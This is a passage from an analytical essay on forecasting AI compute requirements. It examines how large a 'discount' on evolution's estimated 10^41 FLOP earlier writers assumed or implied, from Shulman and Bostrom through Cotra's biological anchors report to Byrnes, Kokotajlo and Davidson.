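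This leaves stronger selection, fewer local optima and better-chosen mutations, and savings from these could roughly multiply. Some of these savings are limited. Avoiding mutations that kill embryos before their brains develop would save very little, because the total counts only computation by nervous systems. The total covers a billion years, so to save 5 OOM just by avoiding local optima, an engineer would have to fit all the real progress into the equivalent of 10,000 years. Savings of 25 OOM would therefore need much stronger selection, much better-chosen mutations, or something that isn't on the list.

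One possible saving comes from simulating a smaller population. Almost all of the paper's 10^25 neurons belong to animals that are not our ancestors, and fewer than 10^18 belong to humans. A project that never simulated more than 10^18 neurons at once would save 7 OOM if it needed no extra generations. It probably would need some, because a smaller population tries fewer variants in each generation. The engineer would also have to guess which lineages to keep, and would lose the predators, prey and competitors that made intelligence useful. So 7 OOM is only a starting point, but the paper's own numbers were enough for a rough estimate of at least this part of the saving.

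The list as a whole supports a positive discount, provided that nothing equally large is missing from the total, but it doesn't support 5, 10, 25 or any other particular figure. The spread of 20 OOM, from 5 to 25, can't settle the premise about computers, because the gap of 18 to 28 OOM lies partly inside that range and partly above it. The spread is even less useful for finding a compute requirement, because combined with the uncertainty about neurons, it allows anything from 10^9 to 10^39 FLOP/s for a one-year run.

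### The case for declining to estimate

Declining to choose a figure was reasonable in 2012. Nobody had evolved anything close to general intelligence in software, so there was no successful search to compare with nature's. Researchers could measure savings on small problems, but those savings might grow or shrink on a problem as large as evolving general intelligence. A published figure of 10 orders of magnitude would also have looked like a finding, and other writers would probably have repeated it without the doubts.

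Shulman and Bostrom also didn't need a number for their purpose. They were examining an argument that other people might make, so they only had to point out that one of its premises lacked support. Anyone relying on that premise would have to supply the estimate.

Shulman and Bostrom could also rely on their looser "argument from problem difficulty", which needs no estimate of computing power. They warn that it depends on optimism about engineers, which needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. With enough optimism, they add, the evolutionary argument becomes unnecessary, because engineers could be expected to solve even extremely difficult problems. A discount also needs outside evidence, because evolution's success is not evidence of how much more efficiently people can search.

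A forecaster who uses the evolutionary total can't leave the discount unspecified in the same way, because omitting it amounts to setting it at zero. The forecaster can instead give a probability distribution as wide as their uncertainty. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes of AI forecasts in general that refusing to give explicit probabilities "would just hide" the uncertainty "from view".

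A simple probability distribution would have helped here. If every saving between 5 and 25 OOM is equally likely, the chance of closing a gap of 18 OOM is 35%, and the chance of closing one of 28 OOM is zero. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's view that success was doubtful, and it shows how much the result depends on the neuron model. But the calculation treats 5 and 25 OOM as firm limits, and Shulman and Bostrom never say they are.

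### Where the idea came from

People expected engineers to beat natural selection long before anyone tried to count evolution's computation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom quotes Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that programmers should build a machine with a child's mind and then educate it. Turing compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, but hoped it would be faster because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages". He added that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations. He didn't say how much faster the search would be.

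Shulman and Bostrom report that Eric Baum, in *What is Thought?* (2004), very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, and argued that evolution could not have produced humans by brute force. DNA has four letters, so if each creature counts as one trial, 10^40 trials would be enough to test every possible sequence of 66 letters. Animal genomes have millions or billions of letters, so natural selection must have exploited regularities in the problem, as good search algorithms do. A forecaster who imagines evolution as random guessing will therefore overestimate how much computation an engineer can save.

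The closest predecessor is *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the doctoral thesis of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The thesis is mainly about ideal agents with unlimited computing power, but its last chapter discusses how people might build intelligent machines. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Legg accepted that evolution's full computation was far out of reach but argued that people could repeat its progress much faster and with less computation. One of his reasons was that nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so the relevant part of evolution is short. They say he also discussed how natural selection favours many things besides intelligence, and how a smooth series of pure intelligence tests might do better.

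The 2012 total already accounts for Legg's point about nervous systems. A forecaster who starts from that total and applies a further discount for skipping earlier evolution would count the same saving twice. His point about intelligence tests is a reason for a discount, and it is on the 2012 list.

### The restatement in Superintelligence

Bostrom's book repeats the calculation and the list almost word for word, and gives the savings as 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. It also repeats the range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, with the same error at the low end. For comparison, it uses a newer supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

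In the paper, Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be enough, whereas in the book Bostrom calls the result "disappointingly indeterminate". He finds it plausible that "vast efficiency gains are achievable" but says they are very hard to bound. He concludes that, without further work, evolutionary arguments can't meaningfully constrain expectations about how difficult human-level AI is or when it will arrive. This conclusion better fits a list without sizes, because it no longer implies that the savings are probably too small.

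The paper says that the argument might require engineers to find savings of thirty orders of magnitude. In the book, Bostrom drops that claim and uses the number thirty differently. He supposes that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^30 of the planets where simple replicators arise, in which case the estimate of the computing required could be too low by thirty orders of magnitude.

Bostrom is also more cautious in the book about whether engineers outperform evolution. They have matched or beaten it at flight and sonar, but they lag far behind it in self-repair, immune defence and growing a body into its shape. He therefore treats evolution's success as an upper limit on how difficult intelligence is to design, and says this limit could be far above what engineers can do. These examples are a reason to give some probability to a discount of zero or even a negative one.

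### The $500 billion project

Paul Christiano estimated some of the savings in a comment in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of the book. He began with the gap of 10–20 OOM between his version of Bostrom's estimate and the computation $500 billion could buy. That sum was his conservative guess at what a successful rerun of evolution would be worth, and he thought it would pay for about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. He expected the gap to shrink to 5–15 OOM in 35 years if hardware kept improving at the same rate, but he thought that rate was unlikely to continue.

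With the book's actual range the gap is 11 to 24 OOM, but Christiano's comment goes further than the book, because he suggested how large three of the savings might be:

- Gradient descent could save as much as 10 OOM, since its advantage can grow in proportion to the number of parameters.
- A well-designed test might judge a person's fitness in an hour as accurately as nature does in a lifetime, which would save about 5 OOM.
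- Better mutation rates and similar improvements might save a few more.

If "a few" means three, these add up to 18 OOM, which would close most of the gap he described. He thought there was more than a 1% chance that a clean theoretical understanding of evolution would make the project feasible with 2014 computers.

These are guesses about what is possible, and adding them together is probably too generous. Gradient descent replaces random mutation, so a project that uses it gains nothing from better mutation rates. The hour-long test saves 5 OOM for a human, because 30 years is about 260,000 hours. But most of the neurons in the total belong to insects, and for an insect that lives a month, the same test saves less than 3 OOM. Removing the mutation savings and using this smaller figure reduces the sum to about 13 OOM, which is more than the low end of even the book's gap but far less than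 the high end.

One commenter in the discussion thought Christiano had understated the third saving, because a program can discard most of its candidates to improve the search and let the rest reproduce according to their scores on an intelligence test. Another worried that the estimate leaves out overruns, which are usual in large software projects. Grace replied that overruns might add a factor of two, which is small compared with an uncertainty of many orders of magnitude.

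A commenter named leplen objected that the total covers the neurons but not the fitness function. This is partly a misreading, since Bostrom uses the neuron count to estimate the fitness function's computation. But leplen also doubted that computation was the main obstacle, because somebody would have to devise a series of tasks on which general intelligence beats specialised tricks, and nobody knows which pressures produced it in our ancestors. All three of Christiano's savings depend on engineers having already solved this problem.

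## The 2020 biological anchors report: no discount at first, up to five orders later

Paul Christiano, who guessed the size of three possible savings in the 2014 discussion, was one of the two advisers whose conversations with Cotra led to her report. She used a two-part discount instead of estimating savings one by one as he had. The first part is a probability distribution for what engineers could save with 2020 algorithms, with a median of zero, and the second is a rule for later improvement, which takes off up to 5 OOM by 2100.

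### The starting distribution

Cotra first drew a distribution for evolution's total computation, with a median of about 10^41 FLOP. Its width reflects her uncertainty about how long nervous systems have existed, how many animals were alive at a time and how much a worm's nervous system computes. She then multiplied it by a factor for how much computation 2020 methods would need compared with natural selection. The factor's exponent follows a skew-normal curve (a bell curve with one tail stretched), with a median of about 0 orders of magnitude, a standard deviation of about 5 orders and the longer tail on the low side.

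If this hypothesis is right, evolution's amount of computation has about an even chance of being enough. Much less might also be enough, with the probability falling slowly as the amount shrinks. Needing vastly more is less likely than needing vastly less.

The sizes of the tails depend on how skewed the curve is, but a skew-normal curve has a maximum skewness. The table gives the probabilities at the two extremes, and Cotra's distribution lies between them.

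| Requirement compared with the evolutionary total | No skew | Greatest possible skew |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 OOM lower | 2% | 6% |
| At least 5 OOM lower | 16% | 20% |
| At least 5 OOM higher | 16% | 6% |

A median discount of zero therefore still leaves a chance of about one in five or six of saving at least 5 OOM. The chance of saving 25 OOM, the largest of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, is less than one in a thousand, although their examples applied to a larger total. The long tail also pulls the average down, so the average discount is between 0 and 1 OOM.

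In the report, 5 is both the standard deviation expressing Cotra's uncertainty about 2020 methods and the cap on how much those methods can improve afterwards. The two uses are unrelated, and someone who cites the report for "five orders of magnitude" could mean either.

Cotra also uses "2020 algorithms" loosely, to mean what researchers could train after two to five years of trying, starting from the methods of 2020. At the rate of progress she assumes for this hypothesis, those years would bring 0.3 to 0.75 OOM of improvement, so the starting distribution may already include a little of the improvement she subtracts later.

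Filan raised a harder problem when he asked whether someone who built the same model in 2050 would start from the same place and subtract the same future progress again. Cotra agreed that her method is "kind of timeless". She said she could have made the basic argument in 1950 or 1960 and might have reached the same central estimate as in 2020. The problem applies directly to the evolution anchor, because the calculation of 10^41 doesn't depend on the year it is done. If Cotra had set the discount to zero in 2010 and halved the requirement every two years, her median for 2020 would have been 1.5 OOM lower.

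Cotra answered that she had made her distribution for the size of a transformative model wide enough to cover ten years of progress in either direction. The same answer works for the evolution anchor, since ten years of progress is about 1.5 OOM, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 5. It works less well over longer periods. If the computation required halves every two years, it falls by 9 OOM in sixty years, whereas Cotra told Filan that a forecast made in 1960 would have assumed one to three OOM of progress by now. The zero discount is a convention about where to start, and she had no measurement that tied it to the methods of 2020.

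### Up to five orders by 2100

For the evolution hypothesis, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the required computation every two years, with room for about 5 OOM of improvement. One halving is 0.301 OOM, so the cap takes this long to reach:

5 ÷ 0.301 = 16.6 halvings

16.6 × 2 years = 33 years

At a constant rate, the median would fall from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to 10^39.5 in 2030, 10^38 in 2040 and 10^36 in 2053. Cotra instead used a logistic curve, on which progress is steady at first and slows as it nears the ceiling. Her median for 2100 is 10^36.

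The two-year halving time is a judgement Cotra based mainly on image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this because researchers can work directly on reducing the computation a benchmark needs, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares recent estimates for language models, which give an even shorter halving time of six to eight months.

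Even less evidence supports the cap. Cotra told Filan that she "basically made up" the caps. For hardware, she started from the 12 OOM improvement in prices over the previous 75 years and guessed that the next 80 would bring half as much. For algorithms, she had almost nothing to work from. She set lower algorithm caps for hypotheses on which training already takes less compute, because she assumed that methods there are closer to the best possible. The cap is 2 OOM for the hypothesis that needs the least compute and 5 OOM for the evolution hypothesis.

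That ordering makes sense, because a search as wasteful as natural selection leaves more room for improvement. But the same reasoning suggests 5 OOM could be too little. By Shulman and Bostrom's neuron counts, simulating a smaller population might save up to 7 OOM on its own. Cotra's cap implies that if engineers couldn't beat natural selection in 2020, they wouldn't beat it by much more than a factor of 100,000 this century, at least in the median case.

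This has little effect on her own results. She told Filan that they are more sensitive to the rate of progress than to the caps, which take effect only after about 2060, when most of the period she cared about has passed. The cap matters more to a forecaster who uses only the evolutionary total and looks further ahead.

### The savings she expected

Although Cotra's median was zero, she named smaller populations and clearer signals of fitness as two "relatively straightforward" ways to improve on natural selection.

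The number of animals alive at any time depends on how many their surroundings can feed, and nothing adjusts it to save computation. Cotra thinks populations were probably far too large for an efficient search. A standard result in population genetics supports her. Natural selection can reliably favour a mutation only if its advantage is larger than roughly one divided by the size of the population, because otherwise chance decides the outcome. A population of a million is enough to exploit advantages of a few parts in a million. Cotra's total assumes 10^21 animals, spread over many species. Smaller populations would need more generations, which would cancel part of the saving, as with Shulman and Bostrom's neuron counts.

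Noise is the other source of waste. A clever animal can die in a flood before it breeds, and a dull one can have many offspring, so any one animal's survival is weak evidence of how good its brain is. An engineer could reduce this noise by testing the desired behaviour directly. The number of trials needed to tell a better design from a worse one grows with the square of the noise, so a test with a tenth of the noise needs a hundredth as many trials, which saves two orders of magnitude.

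Cotra gave Filan a similar example, a program that learns to label photographs. If the program gets feedback on only 10% or 1% of its labels, it needs many more photographs to learn as much. At 1%, it would need roughly a hundred times as many.

The two savings overlap. A large population helps average out noise, so an engineer with a cleaner test can also use fewer animals, and some of the saving from a smaller population depends on having that test. Cotra didn't put a number on either saving, but it isn't hard to reach several orders of magnitude, and she said she expected engineers to need substantially less computation than evolution used.

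### Why she left the median at zero

Cotra gave four reasons for leaving the median unchanged. The plainest was simplicity, since the report was already long and she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. That was a sensible use of her time, because the hypothesis has so little weight. Moving its whole distribution down by 5 orders of magnitude would have raised the chance of needing 10^35 FLOP or less by about 30 percentage points under the evolution hypothesis alone, but by only about 3 points in the overall forecast.

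She also relied on her "easy fudge", which lets a possible undercount in the total cancel the savings. This works only if the undercount is as large as the savings. If engineers could save 3 OOM, the true total would have to be about 10^44, which is possible. It is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure for simple neurons and below Erdil's energy bound of 10^45. But if they could save 8 OOM, it would have to be 10^49, well above that bound.

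An undercount offsets savings only if engineers would have to do the computation that the total left out, and they could skip most of it in Cotra's two examples. They wouldn't need to repeat the evolution of the cells that came before true neurons, because they already have artificial neurons. They wouldn't need to simulate animals' DNA either, since a genetic algorithm needs only a string of symbols that it can copy and change, which takes very little computation compared with running a brain. Including either item would raise the total, but it would also raise the appropriate discount by about as much, so the requirement would stay about the same.

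Simulated surroundings are a better candidate, because engineers might need them. Sempere objected that the total omits them, and Ahuja and Schmidt list them among several proposed corrections. Anyone who adds such a correction to 10^41 should also reconsider the discount of zero, because Cotra chose zero partly to cover omissions from the total. Keeping it at zero would count those omissions twice.

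Another reason came from a comparison with Cotra's long-horizon neural network hypothesis. The horizon is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is almost zero for predicting the next word of a text, about ten minutes for a game of StarCraft, and years for natural selection, which depends on whether an animal reproduces. The long-horizon hypothesis assumes that engineers use gradient descent to train a model somewhat larger than the brain, with trials that typically last about a year. Its median is 10^38 FLOP. Lowering the evolution median by more than 3 OOM would have put it below that. Cotra found this strange, because the evolution hypothesis is meant for a world in which engineers' search methods are less efficient than gradient descent.

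This is a reason to keep the hypotheses in order, but it provides little evidence about how wasteful evolution was. If an improved evolutionary search needed only 10^36 FLOP, engineers could use it, so 10^38 could not be the minimum requirement, and the long-horizon estimate would be the one to correct. Cotra wrote that the long-horizon hypothesis "errs conservative", meaning towards too much computation. The comparison would also allow a discount of up to 3 OOM, so it can't explain why she chose zero.

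Cotra uses the evolution anchor hypothesis for the possibility that human designers have improved very little on natural selection, even when natural selection starts from a randomly connected net of a few dozen neurons. If that is what the hypothesis means, a median discount near zero follows almost by definition, and the savings from human design belong in the other hypotheses.

Finally, Cotra expected some machine learning researchers to argue that engineers would need substantially more computation than all animal brains performed. She disagreed but wanted the hypothesis to give their view substantial weight. They could argue that a search might get stuck in one of an astronomical number of bad solutions, or that evolution on Earth was lucky. But Cotra had already set aside 10% for the case in which the requirement is larger than any of her hypotheses would predict. With a median discount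 of zero, half of the evolution hypothesis's 10% also lies above 10^41, so the total chance of needing more than 10^41 is at least 15%. Giving their view weight in both places is hard to justify when she thought they were wrong. The long tail on the low side also conflicts with this reason, since it makes very high requirements less likely.

None of the four reasons is evidence that engineers and natural selection search equally well. Only the possible undercount concerns the quantities themselves, and it could offset at most a few orders of magnitude of savings.

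### The lifetime anchor

Cotra treated the lifetime anchor differently. It starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in its first 32 years, but she set the median three orders of magnitude higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and gave the distribution a long tail towards higher requirements.

She had evidence that machines learn from experience less efficiently than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota took about 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar took 10,000. These figures are 2, 2.3 and 4 orders of magnitude, and their average of 2.8 is close to her shift of 3, which she called somewhat arbitrary. She also thought that babies are born with some knowledge, such as what faces look like, and that engineers would need extra computation to supply it.

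Another of her reasons draws on Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, which found that the inventions tend to use 1 to 3 OOM more energy and take 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture. This is consistent with an evolutionary discount because it compares finished products, not the searches that produced them. Cotra told Filan that a tiny part of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred years, whereas evolution had billions of years to work on eyes. A camera can be much worse than an eye even if people improve cameras far faster than natural selection improved eyes. An upward shift suits the lifetime anchor because that anchor concerns a finished product, the learning procedure of a newborn, whereas the evolution anchor concerns the search that found it.

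A 3 OOM shift in the opposite direction would have put the evolution anchor at 10^38, exactly level with the long-horizon hypothesis.

Cotra then made a correction that limits how large a discount can be. She gave almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the amount that AlphaStar used, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least earned a lot of money from something close to it. Measured from 10^41 FLOP, this rules out discounts above 18 OOM for 2020 methods and weighs against discounts between 14 and 18 OOM. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP, but removed less than 5% of the evolution hypothesis's probability.

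### The genome anchor

The genome anchor comes closest to an explicit discount, because it keeps evolution's goal but changes the search. Natural selection searched among genomes rather than choosing a brain's connections one by one, and a human genome contains only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information. Cotra hypothesizes that engineers could do the same by training a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the genome anchor differs from the evolution anchor in assuming that gradients make this search much more efficient.

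The trials are long, from one to 32 years of simulated experience, because the engineers are looking for the same ability to learn that natural selection favoured. The model needs less computation because it has few parameters. A brain-sized neural network would have about 3 × 10^14, some 400,000 times as many. Cotra assumed that the number of trials grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so the genome-sized model needs about 30,000 times fewer trials. Its median requirement is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which is 7.5 OOM below the evolutionary total.

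Those 7.5 OOM could serve as only a weak estimate of how much computation gradient descent saves over natural selection, because they depend on a rule for training data that Cotra took from ordinary neural networks and applied to a very different kind of model. Each parameter took part in 1 to 100 operations per step in the networks of 2020, but would take part in millions in a genome-sized model with the computing power of a brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, or that gradient descent would work well on it.

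Filan was reminded of HyperNEAT, a method that evolves a small network and uses its output to set all the connections in a large one. He liked the idea but said it doesn't seem to work very well.

Cotra also tested the hypothesis on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. Suppose that a model needs a tenth of a mouse's brainpower to pick up new video games as quickly as people do, and that it needs one hour-long trial for each byte of the genome:

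10^11 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 trials = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

She estimated the price at $2.25 million. Many companies could have afforded that, but researchers who had tried to build models that learn this way had not succeeded by 2020. She estimated about $200 million for an ordinary network with the same computing power, a price that would explain the lack of success. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor, which makes it evidence against a discount of 7.5 OOM for 2020 methods too. The test depends heavily on her guess about how large a brain the task needs.

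### How a low weight does a discount's work

Cotra gave each hypothesis a probability of correctly describing the minimum computation needed. The table lists each hypothesis with the discount it implies, which is the gap between its median and the evolutionary total. The last column shows how much room she allowed for algorithmic progress after 2020.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median for 2020 (FLOP) | Implied discount | Later improvement, at most |
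|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 13 OOM | 2 OOM |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 10 OOM | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 7.5 OOM | 3 OOM |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 6.5 OOM | 3 OOM |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 3 OOM | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 0 | 5 OOM |
| More than any of these | 10% | None given | Negative | None given |

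The three hypotheses that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%. The median of the whole forecast therefore falls in the medium-horizon range, around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's forecast as a whole implies a discount of 6 or 7 OOM from the evolutionary total for 2020 algorithms, even though she subtracted nothing from the evolution anchor itself.

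Weights do this by moving probability to hypotheses that require less computation. The probability that the requirement is 10^35 FLOP or less is roughly one in seven under the evolution hypothesis alone, but about one in two under Cotra's full set of weights. A forecaster using only the evolution hypothesis would need to subtract about 6 orders of magnitude from its estimates to get the same probability.

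A forecast that uses only the 10^41 figure and Cotra's median discount of zero leaves out her belief that engineers could probably do much better than natural selection. She expressed that belief mainly by giving 80% of the probability to hypotheses with lower requirements, so the median shouldn't be used without the rest of her model.

A forecaster might also make the opposite mistake and count evolution's inefficiency twice, first by lowering the evolution anchor's weight because gradient descent is more efficient than natural selection, and then by subtracting several orders of magnitude from the anchor for the same reason. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, responded to evolution's inefficiency by cutting the anchor's weight to 3%. After such a cut, a further discount needs a separate justification, such as a less demanding target.

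Giving the evolution hypothesis a low weight makes it less probable but leaves its estimate at 10^41, so the forecast keeps some chance that engineers will save no computation compared with evolution. A discount instead lowers every estimate, including the highest.

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. As a check, she gave every hypothesis the same weight, and her median hardly changed. This is because, with six equal weights, the halfway point in the table falls between the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, at about 10^34 FLOP, which implies a discount of 7 OOM. The chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed much more, because equal weights triple the lifetime hypothesis's weight.

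She assigned the last 10% of her probability to the case where engineers would need more computation than even the evolution hypothesis predicts, and she had no estimate of how much they would need. When she worked out dates, she assumed that in this case nobody would build transformative AI before 2100, however much algorithms improved.

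## Figures used or implied by later forecasters

Most forecasters who responded to Cotra's report thought she had set the requirement too high, and a few thought evolution didn't belong in the calculation at all. Hardly any stated a discount. They usually gave an amount of computation instead, and subtracting its exponent from 41, the exponent of Cotra's evolutionary total, gives the implied discount. These discounts range from 5 to 16 orders of magnitude. Much of that spread comes from forecasters having different algorithms and targets in mind.

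### Repeating a lifetime instead of evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, implied the largest discount in his 2020 comments on Cotra's draft. He criticised her genome anchor for treating a stretch of life as a single training trial. He thought a human life was more like a whole training run, because the brain acquires almost all its information while it is learning. He compared an adult's synapses to the parameters of a trained model, and the genome to the hyperparameters, the small number of settings that engineers choose before training starts.

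The compute requirement then depends on how many times engineers have to restart training with new settings. Byrnes guessed 10 to 100 times, "not based on anything in particular". As far as he knew, OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once, after finding good settings on smaller models. At Cotra's 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, 10 to 100 runs take 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which implies a discount of 15 to 16 OOM.

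Evolution's 10^41 FLOP would pay for 10^17 human lifetimes, so his reasoning can be written as a formula:

implied discount = 17 − log10(number of lifetime-long runs)

If engineers needed a million runs, the implied discount would fall to 11 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who accepts the analogy only has to estimate how many learning algorithms engineers must try in full-length runs.

Byrnes argued for a small figure in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Automated search, he wrote, suits programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but their principles are simple enough for people to discover. People had designed all the well-known ones, and automated search had at most adjusted their settings.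 He also named an obstacle that only evolution faced, since a new program can start with a library of ideas people have already written down. Early humans gained little from being able to absorb ideas before others shared any, or from sharing ideas before others could absorb them.

These are good reasons to expect far fewer than 10^17 runs, but Byrnes counts only full-length runs of an algorithm that researchers have already found, whereas evolution's total includes every failed design. Suppose that finding the algorithm takes 10,000 researchers ten years. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, more than the training runs. Counting this work would reduce the implied discount to about 13.5 OOM. A forecaster who only wants to know how much hardware to buy can leave this work out, but then some of the discount reflects uncounted human thought.

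The figure also depends on a different algorithm from Cotra's. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes (2021) assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that they will eventually work it out. He said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions. Cotra had considered such low requirements less likely because, if they were right, some company would probably have succeeded already. Byrnes answered that nobody can use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. His reply is sound, but it means his 15 to 16 OOM can't replace Cotra's zero, which applies to 2020 methods. In her framework, it would count as a breakthrough after 2020, far larger than the 5 OOM of later improvement she allowed.

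On the same assumptions, Byrnes expected a single run to take less than 10^24 FLOP once engineers had refined the algorithm. Some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round a loop, and a programmer can replace such a circuit with one line of code that computes a sine wave. He also rejected the three orders of magnitude that Cotra added to the lifetime anchor for the inferiority of human artifacts. By his estimate, a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, against the brain's 20 watts. The conversion from neurons to FLOP therefore already includes a 10,000-fold loss of efficiency, and a further penalty would count that loss twice. If he is right and a run takes 10^23 FLOP, ten runs would imply a discount of 17 OOM.

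### Simulated evolution on a smaller budget

Byrnes avoids evolution altogether, but Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, considered what it would take to repeat it. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagined that computers had become 12 orders of magnitude faster in 2016 and asked what AI developers would have built in the next five years. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP, so similar projects would have had about 10^35. According to a comment under *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022), a list of responses to Cotra's report, Kokotajlo later described his post as the closest he had come to a public rebuttal of Cotra.

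One of his five imaginary projects, Crystal Nights, evolves creatures in a virtual world and is named after a Greg Egan short story with a similar plot. Its budget of 10^35 FLOP is 6 OOM below Cotra's evolutionary total, so the project works only if its designers can search a million times more efficiently than evolution did.

In discussions of the post, Kokotajlo defended this by arguing that the designers wouldn't need accurate physics and could choose laws that are easy to compute and likely to produce intelligent life. He said they could also start from something about as clever as a chimpanzee. He thought another of his imaginary projects, a scaled-up game-playing system, would arguably be that clever.

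Easier physics saves nothing from 10^41, because Cotra's total never included the environment. It could help only by making intelligence evolve sooner. The head start, however, could account for the whole gap. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly seven million years ago, or 2 × 10^14 seconds. If a million of our ancestors were alive at a time, and each had a third of a modern brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, then

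10^6 × 3 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP

This is close to his budget. But the calculation leaves out the computation needed to produce the chimpanzee, and it assumes that no other species had to be simulated. A commenter similarly objected that a huge amount of the work is already done if you start from a chimpanzee, and that anyone who could build one would have much less need to rerun evolution. So 6 OOM is a plausible discount for the last stage of human evolution, but it is little guide to the discount for earlier stages.

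The gap also depends on how much the project spends. Cotra estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, so 10^35 FLOP on the imaginary computers would cost about $1 million. A company willing to spend $1 billion could buy 10^38 FLOP and would need a discount of only 3 OOM.

Kokotajlo first gave a 90% chance that 12 extra orders of magnitude of computation would be enough for transformative AI using the ideas of 2020, then lowered it to 80% after hearing objections. That probability covers every method, not just simulated evolution. Cotra's full set of weights gives about 50% for the same amount of computation.

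One reviewer objected that the scenarios describe what goes into each project and leave readers to imagine what comes out. Knowing that a budget covers 100 million evaluations of candidate designs doesn't tell anyone what the best candidate will be able to do. Another commenter tested a neighbouring scenario, in which engineers scan a brain and use evolutionary search to fill in what the scan missed. For the worm *C. elegans*, such a search would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP:

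302 neurons × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds × 10,000 simulated worms

This would have cost about $3, yet the commenter hadn't heard of anybody producing a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people are, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually and ours can't. He also wasn't sure whether anybody had tried hard. The example is a reason for caution about every figure in this comparison, because an affordable search can still fail if nobody knows how to set it up.

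### Requirements for 2020 methods

Kokotajlo also had his own estimate of the computation needed, which wasn't based on evolution. He later recalled that his median in 2021 was about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which implies a discount of 11.5 OOM.

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023 that Habryka published, Kokotajlo explained why his figure was lower than Cotra's. He had become less enthusiastic about comparisons with the human brain, and he doubted that a model needs most of its training on long tasks. He suggested that 100 trillion short examples, plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each, might be enough. If a short example lasts about a second, each part contains 10^14 seconds of experience, so the long tasks only double the training. If all 100 trillion examples had to last a million seconds, training would take a million times as much experience as the short examples alone,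 so this disagreement can change the estimate by about 6 OOM.

The economic modeller Tom Davidson assumed a much higher requirement. His 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, studied how long it would take to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do practically all of them. In a shorter account, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave his median requirement for AGI as 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which he called "pretty large". This implies a discount of 5 OOM. He also considered a median of about 10^31 FLOP, which would imply a discount of 10 OOM, and found that it made the transition significantly faster.

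Davidson's model includes evolution only through Cotra's work. Davidson wrote that he used her distribution for the training requirement, which gives the evolution anchor a 10% weight. He made no separate estimate of how efficient evolution's search was. Their medians differ slightly. Cotra's weights put hers at 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP, and Davidson's stricter target may explain the difference.

In his model, the implied discount also depends on how capable the target system is. Davidson thought AGI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do only a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the less capable system needs 10^32, which implies a discount of 9 OOM. He considered a gap of 1 to 8 OOM between the two systems plausible, which gives a discount of 6 to 13 OOM for the less capable one.

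Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he quoted for Cotra's model, although both used the same distribution of compute requirements. The difference came from larger spending and from AI speeding up its own development.

### Changing the weight or the purpose

A forecaster who thinks evolution was wasteful can give the evolution anchor less weight rather than change its compute estimate. Marius Hobbhahn did this, cutting the weight to 3%. Ahuja and Schmidt record no figure from him for the inefficiency itself, and this lower weight doesn't imply a discount the way a compute requirement does.

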